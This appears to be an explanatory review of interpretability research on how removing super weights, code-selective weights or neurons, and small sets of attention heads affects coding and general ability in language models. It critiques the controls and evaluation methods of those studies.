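A few weights can affect everything a model does. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed a single weight in the original Llama 7B, after which the model could produce only gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. A perplexity of 5.7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

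When Yu and colleagues kept this weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than it, average accuracy fell only to 69.2%. They found between one and six such super weights in each model they list.

All the identified super weights are outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons, usually in early layers. In Llama 7B, the super weight multiplies the strong output of an early-layer neuron, producing an extremely large value at one position in the residual stream. That value persists through the later layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight shrinks this value by 75%. Restoring the value by hand recovers about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

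Without the super weight, the model becomes much more likely to produce punctuation and common words such as "the". After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. This change will impair any task that requires a particular word or symbol, including writing a program.

Even this general failure can look selective. Llama 7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 73.5% to 0.5%, but its WinoGrande score fell only from 70.0% to 56.1%. That 13.9-point loss is almost the same as the 13.5 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when Kim and colleagues removed the supposed Coding Spot, yet they counted WinoGrande among the preserved abilities.

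OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows an even larger gap. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing two of the model's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024. A model with perplexity that high could hardly write a working program. Yet it still scored 60.5% on the easier part of ARC, down from 73.3%, and 62.3% on WinoGrande, down from 67.5%, so it retained about 0.73 and 0.70 of its above-chance accuracy. A study that compared HumanEval with these two tests would probably report that zeroing two weights out of seven billion had destroyed coding and mostly spared general ability.

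Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in all five models for which they had super weight positions from Yu and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing three weights reduced scores on both multiple-choice tests to about chance. To check whether the positions depend on the text, they ran 1,000 Wikipedia samples through OLMo 1B. Nine weight positions were associated with the largest spikes in activity in every sample, which suggests that the model uses these weights for text in general. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are similarly pivotal in mixture-of-experts models.

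It is unknown whether the 200,000 weights in Kim and colleagues' study include any super weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest of the relevant weights in Llama 3.1 8B and found no effect, but they chose these weights by size alone, which had already failed to identify the important ones in Llama 7B. They did not search this model for the spikes in activity that reveal super weights. The gradient score could also miss a super weight whose average gradient is close to zero. Super weights therefore don't explain the Coding Spot result by themselves, but they show that removing even less than 0.0025% of a model's weights can cause a general failure that does not fully show up in multiple-choice tests.

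### Excluding weights that matter for ordinary text

A simple remedy is to calculate the same score on ordinary prose and exclude the weights that rank highly there. Kum and colleagues, who share one author with the Coding Spot study, did this with the same code dataset and Wikipedia articles in six languages. They took the top 0.1% of weights for code and discarded any that were also in the top 0.1% for Wikipedia, then repeated this with cut-offs of 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%.

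For each code set, they also zeroed a control set that shared no weights with it. The control set had the same number of weights from each part of the model and a similar distribution of weight sizes. The table gives the results at the 0.5% cut-off as retained fractions, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in the last column.

| Model | Weights zeroed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
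| Llama 3.1 8B | code set | 0 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 8.3 → 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | control set | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 8.3 → 9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | code set | 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 13.3 → 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | control set | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 13.3 → 14.9 |
| Mistral 7B | code set | 0 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 6.3 → 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | control set | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 6.3 → 6.6 |

These results are much better evidence for selectivity than the original study offers. In Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval fell to zero while the model kept 81% of its GSM8K score. Untargeted rounding and layer removal never left code more than 12 percentage points below GSM8K, so the 81-point gap is unlikely to arise just because written answers are fragile in general. Llama 3.1 8B shows a clear gap at the lower cut-off of 0.25%, where it kept 6% of its HumanEval score and 58% of its GSM8K score.

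The control sets also supply some of what Kim and colleagues' study lacked. At the 0.1% cut-off, removing the control weights lowered Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score only from 62.8% to 62.2%. That removal was 40 times the size of Kim and colleagues' smallest, so losing 200,000 weights can hardly explain their results by itself. The weights they removed must have been unusually important, but it is still unclear whether they were important for coding in particular.

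Excluding the Wikipedia weights seems to reduce the harm to general ability. At 0.1%, Llama 3.1 8B retained 0.46 of its HumanEval score, 0.50 of its GSM8K score and 0.87 of its HellaSwag score. After Kim and colleagues' smallest removal, the retained fractions were 0.03 for GSM8K and 0.57 for HellaSwag. This suggests that weights shared with ordinary text caused much of the damage in the earlier study, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies prepared and tested the models differently. Kum and colleagues did not also zero the highest-scoring code weights without the exclusion, a comparison that would have settled the question.

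Kum and colleagues' code sets still affect more than code. Zeroing one raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text by 84%, compared with 14% for the control set. The sharp cut-off may be part of the reason, since a weight just outside the top 0.5% for Wikipedia stays in the code set however much it matters for prose. GSM8K scores also fell in every model, and the paper calls the sets "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", which seems a fair description. In Mistral, though, most of the fall in GSM8K also occurred with the control set, which lowered the score from 54% to 39%, compared with 32% for the code set. Each result comes from a single run with a single control set, so differences of a few points mean little.

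A larger cut-off adds weights to the code set but also excludes more weights that matter for Wikipedia. That may be why Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on GSM8K at 0.25% (47.5%) than at 0.1% (40.5%), although its HumanEval score fell from 28.7% to 3.7%. If larger cut-offs only added shared weights to a core set used purely for coding, the GSM8K score would be expected to fall too.

It is also unclear which part of coding ability the removal destroys. Wikipedia contains few semicolons, indented blocks or nested brackets, so excluding the weights that matter for Wikipedia does not exclude any that mainly help the model produce such symbols. Without them, every program may contain a syntax error, even if the model still knows how to solve the problem. The model would score zero on HumanEval whether it had lost the syntax or the ability to solve problems. Asking the damaged model to explain an algorithm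 in words, or to choose between a correct and an incorrect program, would help distinguish these two losses.

### Whether the weights form a fixed region

Kum and colleagues tested how stable the set of weights selected for code is when a model changes slightly. They rounded each model's weights to four bits, pruned 30% of them, or trained the model with LoRA, which makes limited changes to the weights. They used several variants of rounding and pruning, for a total of 21 pairs of original and altered models. They then zeroed the original model's code set in each altered model, and the HumanEval score fell to zero or close to it almost every time.

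When the researchers used the same procedure to select a new set of weights from the altered model, it typically contained only about 60% of the original set, and in one case 22%. Repeating the selection on an unchanged model with different text samples reproduced at least 92.7% of the set on average, so sampling differences cannot explain so large a change. Zeroing the new set was just as damaging, reducing the HumanEval score to zero in 15 of the 21 altered models and to three points or less in five others.

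In 20 of the 21 pairs, zeroing only the weights common to both sets did more harm than zeroing the weights found in only one set. This was true even in most of the cases where the shared weights were the smallest group. But zeroing them eliminated coding completely in only four pairs. The procedure therefore finds a fairly stable core of weights whose removal is harmful, along with many others that vary with slight changes to the model. Because the boundary of the set depends on the model's state and the cut-off, the set is better understood as the top of a ranking than as a separate component.

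## Removing neurons that respond more to code than to other text

Kum and colleagues made their code set more specific by discarding weights that also ranked highly for Wikipedia. An older method, from Pochinkov and Schoots's *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), includes the comparison with ordinary text in the score itself. It ranks neurons by how much more strongly they respond to code than to general text, and removes the highest-ranked first. Pochinkov and Schoots wanted a way to delete dangerous skills from a finished model with little compute. They tested it on coding because it is a powerful skill, has good datasets, and poses little risk in research. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, the method reduced accuracy by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text.

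Pochinkov and Schoots presented *Dissecting Large Language Models* at a workshop in 2023, and the models they tested date from that time or earlier. Besides OPT, they tested Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text; Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; and RoBERTa, which predicts words hidden in the middle of a text and is not built to write programs.

### Scoring each neuron on two kinds of text

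A neuron's activation is the number it produces at one position in the text. Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the activations of every feed-forward neuron over about 100,000 next-token predictions on each of two datasets. One consisted of GitHub files in many programming languages. The other was the Pile, a large public collection of books, papers, emails and web pages, from which they removed text labelled as coming from GitHub. They averaged the size of the activations, ignoring their sign, and took the ratio:

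score = average |activation| on code / (average |activation| on general text + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. They also tried three other measures of activation, such as how often it is positive, but its average size worked most reliably.

Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 2.0 on code and 1.9 on general text, because it does something that all text requires. Neuron B averages 0.30 on code and 0.03 on general text. Scoring neurons by their activation on code alone would rank A far above B. Dividing activation on code by activation on general text gives about 1.05 for A and 10 for B, so B is removed first and A much later.

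Pochinkov and Schoots removed a neuron by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feed-forward neuron than for an attention head, because most feed-forward neurons have activations close to zero on most inputs. They removed the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, ran both datasets through the pruned model, recalculated the scores of the remaining neurons and removed another 2%. After 50 steps, no feed-forward neurons were left.

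The ratio ignores how large the activations are. A neuron C that averages 20 on code and 4 on general text scores 5 and is removed early, although its activation on general text is twice that of A. A neuron's effect on the residual stream also depends on its outgoing weights, but these cancel out of the ratio because they are the same for both kinds of text. The score measures how many times more active a neuron is on code than on other text, so a neuron with a high score can still be essential to both.

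Pochinkov and Schoots seem to have run into this problem when they used the same method to make Llama 2 7B produce fewer toxic comments. Removing 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons lowered its MMLU score only from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second removal of the same size lowered the score to 0% and raised the perplexity above 100,000. They suspect that the second removal included a few "critical neurons" with very large activations. If so, the failure resembles what happens when a super weight is removed.

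### Self-repair

Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated the scores after each step because a model can partly compensate for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an athlete's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they calculated how much the layer's own output raised the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output for a different prompt and measured how far the final score fell.

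When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, later parts of the model made up for about 70% of the layer's lost contribution to the score. If such a layer normally adds 10 to the score, removing it lowers the score by only about 3, so an experimenter who judged the layer by that drop would seriously underestimate its contribution.

A later attention layer often compensated by contributing more than it did in the intact model. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less when an earlier layer was no longer raising it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, might teach a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair. The researchers replaced the outputs of whole layers on factual prompts, so the 70% figure provides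 little evidence about neurons or code.

Through self-repair, removing the neurons that handle some feature of code might activate others that were previously inactive. Ranking the neurons only once, in the intact model, would miss these, whereas ranking them again after some are removed can detect them. In OPT-1.3B, however, a single ranking did slightly better for small removals, by roughly the margin of error. For large removals with a single ranking, accuracy on code oddly began to rise as more neurons were removed. Recalculating the ranking is a sensible precaution, but these results are not good evidence that coding neurons have backups.

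### How far code and general text came apart

Pochinkov and Schoots measured accuracy as the share of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction was correct. This measure has an advantage over the comparisons in most lesion studies because each prediction is one token long for both code and general text. The result therefore cannot come from comparing long programs with multiple-choice answers. Guessing also gives low accuracy on both datasets.

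Removing some of OPT-6.7B's feed-forward neurons reduced its accuracy by 5% on general text and around 35% on code. Removing more brought the losses to 20% and about 80%. These losses are percentages of the intact model's accuracy. The smaller OPT-1.3B initially predicted 70.5% of code tokens and 51.3% of general tokens. If OPT-6.7B started from the same values, its accuracy after the second removal was about 14% on code and 41% on general text.

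OPT-6.7B's perplexity also rose much more on code, increasing 64-fold by the time its perplexity on general text had doubled. Since 64 is six doublings, the average prediction error, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose six times as much on code. But a doubling is still serious damage, and is more than the 84% rise on Wikipedia text that Kum and colleagues caused in Llama 3.1 8B. Pochinkov and Schoots describe their method as "hardly affecting performance on the retain dataset", which fits the larger effect on code much better than it fits the doubling on general text.

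To compare models, the researchers subtracted the loss on general text from the loss on code and reported the largest difference over the 50 steps. The table gives this difference for feed-forward neurons and for attention neurons, which are the individual numbers in a head's output before it is added to the residual stream.

| Model | Trained with dropout | Gap, feed-forward neurons | Gap, attention neurons |
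|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | no | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The gaps are probably differences between relative losses, like the 60 points between the larger OPT model's losses of 80% and 20%. If they were differences between losses in raw accuracy, OPT-1.3B would have lost 59.6 of its 70.5 points on code even if it lost nothing on general text.

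Code separated from general text more cleanly in the feed-forward neurons of the three models trained with dropout, but not in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make models more redundant, and so make code harder to separate, but they now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised. This is possible, but Pythia is the only model trained without dropout, and the models differ in their training data and design. A fair test would train the same model with and without dropout.

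Removing whole attention heads separated coding from general language ability much less well than removing neurons of either kind. On a more lenient accuracy measure, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten and ignores the 50 most common tokens, removing heads produced gaps of 15.1 in OPT-1.3B, 15.1 in Galactica-1.3B and 18.9 in Pythia-1.4B. Removing feed-forward neurons produced gaps of 65.6, 65.6 and 38.7 in the same three models.

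Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as expected if programming languages share both symbols and the reasoning needed to use them. Separation was also worse in smaller models than in larger ones.

### What random removal does to the same scores

Taking the largest gap over 50 steps inflates any method's result, because the gap varies between steps even when neurons are removed at random. The useful figure is the difference between the targeted gap and the largest gap from random removal. Pochinkov and Schoots ran this control but show the results only in charts, without a number to compare with the 59.6.

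They report that the best gap from random removal changed when they reversed the task and tried to remove general text while keeping code. If random damage had lowered both accuracies equally, the gap would have been close to zero in both directions. Random damage must therefore lower accuracy more on one kind of text than on the other, even when every answer is a single token. In the reversed task, some methods for choosing attention neurons did worse than random choice.

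Pochinkov and Schoots excluded text labelled as GitHub from the Pile, but the rest of the Pile also contains code, for instance in answers to programming questions. Some of the 20% loss on "general" text may therefore be a loss on code, which would make the method look less selective than it is.

### How many neurons had gone

Pochinkov and Schoots do not state how many steps came before each quoted loss, so it is unclear whether these results concern a small part of the model. There was at least one step, which removes 2% of the feed-forward neurons. OPT-6.7B has 32 layers with 16,384 of these neurons each, so one step removes about 10,500 neurons. Each neuron has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, so the step removes about 86 million weights, or 1.3% of the model. This is about 430 times the 200,000 weights in Kim and colleagues' smallest removal.

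The true number for an 80% loss on code is probably a good deal higher, since Pochinkov and Schoots describe the loss as fairly continuous in the number of neurons removed. To give some idea of the scale, *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) later applied the same approach to another model, Mistral 7B. Lowering accuracy on a chosen kind of text by 20% required removing an average of 3.4% of the model's feed-forward neurons, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The average covers all the kinds of text studied, so the number for code could be well above or below it. In Mistral 7B, 3.4% is about 15,600 neurons, which is a small share of the model but too many for a researcher to examine one by one.

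### The same approach on Mistral 7B

Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the code experiment on a newer model and extended it to 19 kinds of text. For each kind, they started with the intact model, removed the neurons selected for that kind until accuracy on it had fallen by about 20%, and tested the damaged model on all the others. The table shows the damaged models' accuracy on code and six other kinds of text, as a percentage of the intact model's.

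| Kind of text | This text, after removing the code neurons | Code, after removing this text's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 78 |
| GitHub files in the Pile | 80 | 81 |
| StackExchange questions and answers | 86 | 76 |
| ArXiv papers | 95 | 96 |
| Gutenberg books | 93 | 98 |
| Wikipedia | 98 | 99 |
| Biology | 99 | 100 |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on code by 22% and on biology by 1%, while removing the biology neurons lowered accuracy on biology by 22% and left accuracy on code unchanged. A difference in how easily the two domains are impaired cannot explain this double dissociation. The pattern also holds for Wikipedia, where removing the Wikipedia neurons lowered accuracy there by a similar amount and on code by only 1%.

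The result is similar on the measure that Li and Subramani used for their six tasks, the specificity gap. Removing the neurons chosen for code lowered accuracy on code by 22%. Removing those chosen for one of the 16 other kinds of text lowered it by 2% on average, excluding GitHub and StackExchange, which contain programs. The specificity gap is therefore about 20 points. However, the sets differ in size, and the study has no matched random control.

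Removing neurons from Mistral was also about as selective as in the early part of the OPT experiment. Mistral lost 22% on code and an average of 3.4% on those 16 kinds of text, a ratio between six and seven to one. In OPT-6.7B, the ratio was seven to one at the first quoted point and four to one at the second. Selectivity thus seems to fall as more neurons are removed, and the damage in the Mistral study was only fairly mild.

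StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, is an exception to the pattern. Removing the neurons chosen for it harmed code slightly more than removing the neurons chosen for code. Many of its pages are about programming and contain code snippets, so the two selections probably share many neurons. Each set of neurons is labeled by the dataset used to choose it, and a set chosen with another dataset can matter just as much for code.

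### Syntax or programming

Kum and colleagues' code sets may consist largely of weights for syntax, and the ratio score may similarly favour neurons that handle the surface form of code over those that help to solve programming problems. A neuron that tracks indentation would be active throughout a Python file and almost inactive in a novel, so it would score very high. A neuron that helps to choose between two algorithms might also contribute to ordinary reasoning, in which case it would score lower and be removed later.

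Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removes the ability to handle the format of code or the knowledge of coding principles, and they leave the question for future work. Their accuracy measure cannot distinguish the two, because they never tested whether the models could write programs that run. A large gap can appear without any loss of programming ability. For example, RoBERTa's gap of 58.3 is among the largest in the study, although RoBERTa could not write programs even before pruning.

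An experiment with an untrained model strengthens the objection. Pochinkov and colleagues also scored the neurons of a copy of Mistral with random weights, which has no abilities. For the 1% of neurons that scored highest for each kind of text, the overlaps between kinds of text resembled those in the trained model, though training changed many of them considerably. They take this as a sign that some of the structure exists before training and that training refines it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, likewise find that groups of specialised neurons settle early in training, before the individual neurons do. A simpler explanation for the result in the untrained model is that different kinds of text contain different tokens, which will activate different neurons even in a random network. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that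 a neuron has learned anything about programming, and showing that it has requires removing the neuron from a trained model and measuring the effect.

Two results count against the simplest version of the objection, that the removed neurons only predict common symbols. The first uses an accuracy measure that ignores the 50 most common tokens, which for Python include the newline, several kinds of bracket and words such as "import" and "self". Pochinkov and Schoots found the separation slightly more pronounced on this measure, so the damage reached rarer tokens too. Some of this damage may still be indirect, since a model that can no longer track brackets will also predict the tokens that follow less accurately.

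The second is the result for arXiv papers in Mistral. The Pile's versions of these papers keep their formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language full of backslashes and curly brackets. If the code neurons mainly processed such symbols, removing them should have reduced Mistral's accuracy much more on the papers than on ordinary prose. Mistral kept 95% of its accuracy on the papers, which is between the 93% it kept on Gutenberg books and the 98% on Wikipedia. This is only a partial control, because most of each paper is prose and LaTeX formulas have no meaningful indentation.

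JSON would make a better control, though neither study tested it separately. This data format has nested brackets, quotation marks and usually indentation, but no algorithm. If removing the code neurons harmed performance on JSON as much as on Python, the neurons would mostly serve syntax. If performance on JSON held up, the case for a loss of programming ability would be much stronger.

The Mistral study's MMLU results come closest to testing programming knowledge without any code, but the scores for single subjects are too noisy to support firm conclusions. Removing the code neurons left the model with 92% of its original raw accuracy on high-school computer science, 80% on formal logic and 118% on abstract algebra. The computer science score might suggest that the model kept much of its knowledge of computing, but multiple-choice scores tend to hold up after any kind of damage to a model.

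Retraining could also show whether a pruned model has lost its knowledge of programming or only the means of expressing it. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest counting how many steps of further training the model needs to regain its accuracy on code, but they did not run the test because of its cost. A model that recovered after a few steps would probably have kept most of its knowledge.

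## Silencing a few attention heads

Pochinkov and Schoots separated code from general text much less well when they removed whole attention heads than when they removed neurons. Bair and colleagues, however, argue that many abilities, including coding and mathematics, depend more on small sets of heads than on individual neurons. Their study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and later at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They switched off five heads at a time in six models. Three Llama models lost about a fifth of their MBPP score and three Qwen models lost nearly all of theirs, while the average score on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

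Five heads are about half a percent of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B but a much smaller share of its weights. Each head has its own query weights, which help determine which parts of the text it attends to, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Five heads have about 5.2 million query and output weights, or 0.065% of the model. Groups of four heads share the remaining attention weights, called keys and values, which stay in place for the other heads when one is switched off. Removing five heads is about 26 times the size of Kim and colleagues' smallest removal and a sixteenth the size of what Pochinkov and Schoots removed from OPT-6.7B in a single step.

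### Finding heads with random knockouts

The simplest search switches off each head in turn, removes the one whose absence harms coding most, and repeats with the remaining heads. Finding five heads this way in Llama 3.1 8B takes 5,120 evaluations, each on 100 MBPP coding problems. Bair and colleagues cut the number of evaluations to 200 with compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its values are close to zero.

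In each run they switched off a random set of heads, usually between 1% and 10% of the total, and recorded the model's accuracy. They then assumed that the accuracy in run i was roughly

accuracy_i ≈ b + Σ_j x_j · off_ij

Here off_ij is 1 if head j was off in that run and 0 if it was on, b is the accuracy of the intact model, and x_j is the change that comes from losing head j. With 200 runs and 1,024 unknown values of x, infinitely many solutions fit the data. Lasso regression chooses among them by minimising

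(1/2M) · Σ_i (prediction error in run i)² + λ · Σ_j |x_j|

where M is the number of runs. The second term adds a cost for every head with a non-zero effect, and λ sets how high that cost is, so most estimates end up at exactly zero. The five heads with the most negative values of x become the "code heads".

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. If this holds, theory suggests that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k · log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N the total. For five heads among 1,024, that is about 27 times some constant. The second is additivity, meaning that the harm from losing several heads is about the sum of the harm from losing each. Two heads that can stand in for each other would violate additivity, because losing either one alone would do little harm. The study's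 results for swearing, another ability it tested, mildly violate additivity. Removing four heads cut the number of swear words by 95.3%, but removing a fifth as well lowered the reduction to 85.4%.

Bair and colleagues turned off each head in about the same number of runs. But if 1% of heads are off in each of 200 runs, each head is off in only about two, which is little data for estimating its effect. They tried several settings, kept the one whose selected heads, when turned off, hurt performance most on the 100 problems, and then tested those heads on the full benchmarks.

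### How far the scores fell

The table gives the average results after removing five code heads. The last four columns are retained fractions. The study reports HumanEval for the Llama models only.

| Model | MBPP before and after | MBPP | HumanEval | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4% → 46.7% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% → 35.8% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
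| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% → 25.3% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.0% → 0.0% | 0 | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% → 2.7% | 0.07 | – | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.6% → 4.6% | 0.09 | – | 0.93 | 0.97 |

MBPP scores fell by 11.7, 10.4 and 6.9 percentage points for the Llama models, from the largest model to the smallest, and by 36.0, 34.9 and 49.0 points for the Qwen models. The abstract reports losses of "up to 65%", but that figure is for mathematics.

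Removing the code heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered MBPP by 11.7 points and HumanEval by 16.7, more than random damage to heads would explain. When Bair and colleagues removed random heads instead, MBPP fell by 1.15 points on average (standard deviation 2.28) and HumanEval by 2.68 (standard deviation 1.79). The comparison is a little unfair because a search selected the code heads. But if the random losses follow a normal distribution, removing even the worst of 200 random sets would lower MBPP by only about seven points.

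The results for the smaller Llama models are less convincing. On MBPP, the 1B model lost about seven points. The 3B model lost 10.4 on average, but its loss varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. HumanEval is the better test of whether the heads matter for programming in general, because the search that selected them used MBPP. On HumanEval, the 3B model lost four points and the 1B model lost two. Silencing random heads does about as much harm.

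Bair and colleagues conclude from their results across tasks that larger models localise abilities more strongly. For code in the Llama models, this is true only when the loss is measured in raw points. The 8B model lost more points than the 1B model because it started with a higher score, but all three Llama models lost between 20% and 23% of their scores.

Bair and colleagues checked whether zeroing itself caused the damage by repeating the removal with mean ablation, but only for mathematics. For code, zeroing the outputs of random heads hardly changed the scores, which is some evidence that zeroing itself wasn't the cause. However, the heads chosen for code could still have unusually large average outputs, in which case zeroing them would be more disruptive than zeroing most others.

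### Two heads for mathematics, one for code

The study names heads by layer and position, both counted from zero, so L24H31 is head 31 in layer 24. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ran four kinds of search on GSM8K and three on a set of simple sums, and all seven returned both L15H13 and L16H21. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified the same two heads. In the preprint, removing one head lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points and removing all five lowered it by 48.4, so a large part of the loss comes from a single head.

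The four searches on MBPP agree on only one head, L24H31. They returned 16 different heads in their 20 places, and just one other head, L1H28, appears twice. Yet the sets did comparable harm:

| Search method | Evaluations | Change in MBPP | Change in general average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, repeated five times | 5,120 | −20.0 | −0.3 |
| One head at a time, once | 1,024 | −17.0 | −2.0 |
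| Compressed sensing, balanced | 200 | −16.0 | −2.0 |
| Compressed sensing, fully random | 200 | −9.4 | −0.6 |

These figures are from the preprint, which is why the balanced method's 16.0 differs from the later average of 11.7. The most thorough search found the most selective set in the Llama models. Silencing it removed a third of the model's MBPP score and almost nothing from its general test scores. But if several sets with only one head in common can each remove between a sixth and a third of the MBPP score, the model probably spreads its coding ability over many heads that each contribute a little, and the five on any one list are a sample of them.

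The preprint also gives results for each stage as Bair and colleagues removed the five heads chosen by the balanced search. Removing the first lowered the MBPP score by 1.4 points, the second by a further 7.2, the third by 5.4, and the last two by only 2.0 together. The general average fell by 0.1 points with the first head and by 1.9 after the second, then barely changed. If they followed the published order, the second head was L1H28 and the third L24H31. L1H28 would account for almost half of the harm to MBPP and nearly all of the harm to general ability. L24H31 would account for about five MBPP points with almost no harm to general ability, which would make it the best candidate for a head that serves code specifically.

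### Heads that serve everything

L1H28 shares its key and value weights with L1H29 and L1H31, two of the three heads that Bair and colleagues call universal in this model. Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on both code tests and 1.2% on GSM8K, and its MMLU score fell to about chance. The model gave extremely low probabilities to every option in multiple-choice questions. It answered MBPP problems with the same function each time, a test for prime numbers, and on HumanEval it produced a string of backticks. This one head, with about a million weights of its own, is therefore as essential to this model as a super weight is to others.

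The researchers found universal heads in all three Llama models, always in the first two layers and usually among the last few heads of the layer, and left them out of the code sets. They stress that their method never looks for heads that affect only one task, and they take the specificity of the results as a sign that models are organised this way. Leaving out the universal heads is sensible, much like Kum and colleagues' exclusion of weights that matter for Wikipedia text, but it also selects for specificity, so the small general losses partly reflect that choice.

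The universal heads also show how much a label depends on the choice of tests. These are the retained fractions after removing L0H31 alone from Llama 3.1 8B:

| HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | BoolQ | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Silencing this head lowers the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of general ability, even more than its score on MBPP, a coding test, which shows that the head does not serve programming in particular. A researcher who had run only HumanEval, GSM8K, MMLU and ARC would have concluded that the model needs this single head to program but not to do mathematics or answer exam questions.

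Random controls usually miss rare heads like these. With three universal heads among 1,024, a random set of five includes one of them only about 1.5% of the time, so an experimenter who draws ten or twenty sets will probably not see the damage that removing one can do. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the control did hit such a head. In a 7B model, removing one suspected reasoning head reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 1.4%. As a control, the experimenters removed three random heads from early layers, one at a time. Two of them changed the score by less than two points, and the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The experimenters drew no conclusion about the suspected head, which seems right.

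### Heads that serve a test format

Bair and colleagues found another kind of head in the two smaller Llama models while looking for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Removing L0H16 from Llama 3.2 3B lowered the model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 64.5% to 24.4% and its MMLU score from 60.4% to 24.5%, both about chance. Scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC hardly changed, and the two code scores fell by one or two points. The researchers call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and suggest that their role has more to do with the question format than with the subject. They found none in the 8B model.

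Like MMLU, ARC tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, but its score held up, perhaps because the two are scored differently. MMLU usually requires the letter of an answer, whereas Bair and colleagues probably scored ARC on the full answers. Their 55.2% for the intact Llama 3.1 8B is much closer to the full-answer score that Gu and colleagues list for the similar Llama 3 8B than to its letter score. If the scoring does explain the difference, the 3B model without L0H16 retained its knowledge of biology but could no longer link an answer to its letter.

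The study's published list of code heads for Llama 3.2 3B includes the same head, L0H16. Removing it would have reduced MMLU to chance, but the model kept 59.4% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, after the researchers removed its code heads. They therefore very probably did not remove L0H16 in those runs.

Perhaps the list shows what the search returned before the researchers filtered out heads with wider effects. It could also be a clerical error, because other entries on the list are wrong. The WMDP heads listed for the 3B model are identical to those for the 8B model, and some of them don't exist in the 3B model, which has 28 layers of 24 heads. The study also lists Qwen2.5 3B as having 32 layers but places a code head in layer 33. These errors don't affect the scores, but anyone who repeated the removal using the published list would get a different result for the 3B model.

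### Lost programs or spoiled output

Removing code heads did by far the most harm in the Qwen models, but there are reasons to doubt that these models lost programming ability. Before any heads were removed, MBPP scores fell with model size, from 53.6% for the 3B model to 37.6% for the 7B model and 36.0% for the 14B model, although larger models of the same family normally program better. The 14B model also scored only 45.8% on GSM8K, far below the 7B model's 82.6%. A likely explanation is that the evaluation software marked many of the larger models' correct answers as wrong, perhaps because they included comments or formatting marks that the software was not written to handle.

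In a follow-up from the same group, *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) report that the intact Qwen 3B model scores 60.4% on MBPP. This is almost seven points higher than in the first study, while their score for Llama 3.2 3B differs from the earlier one by less than two points. The Qwen scores may therefore be especially sensitive to evaluation details.

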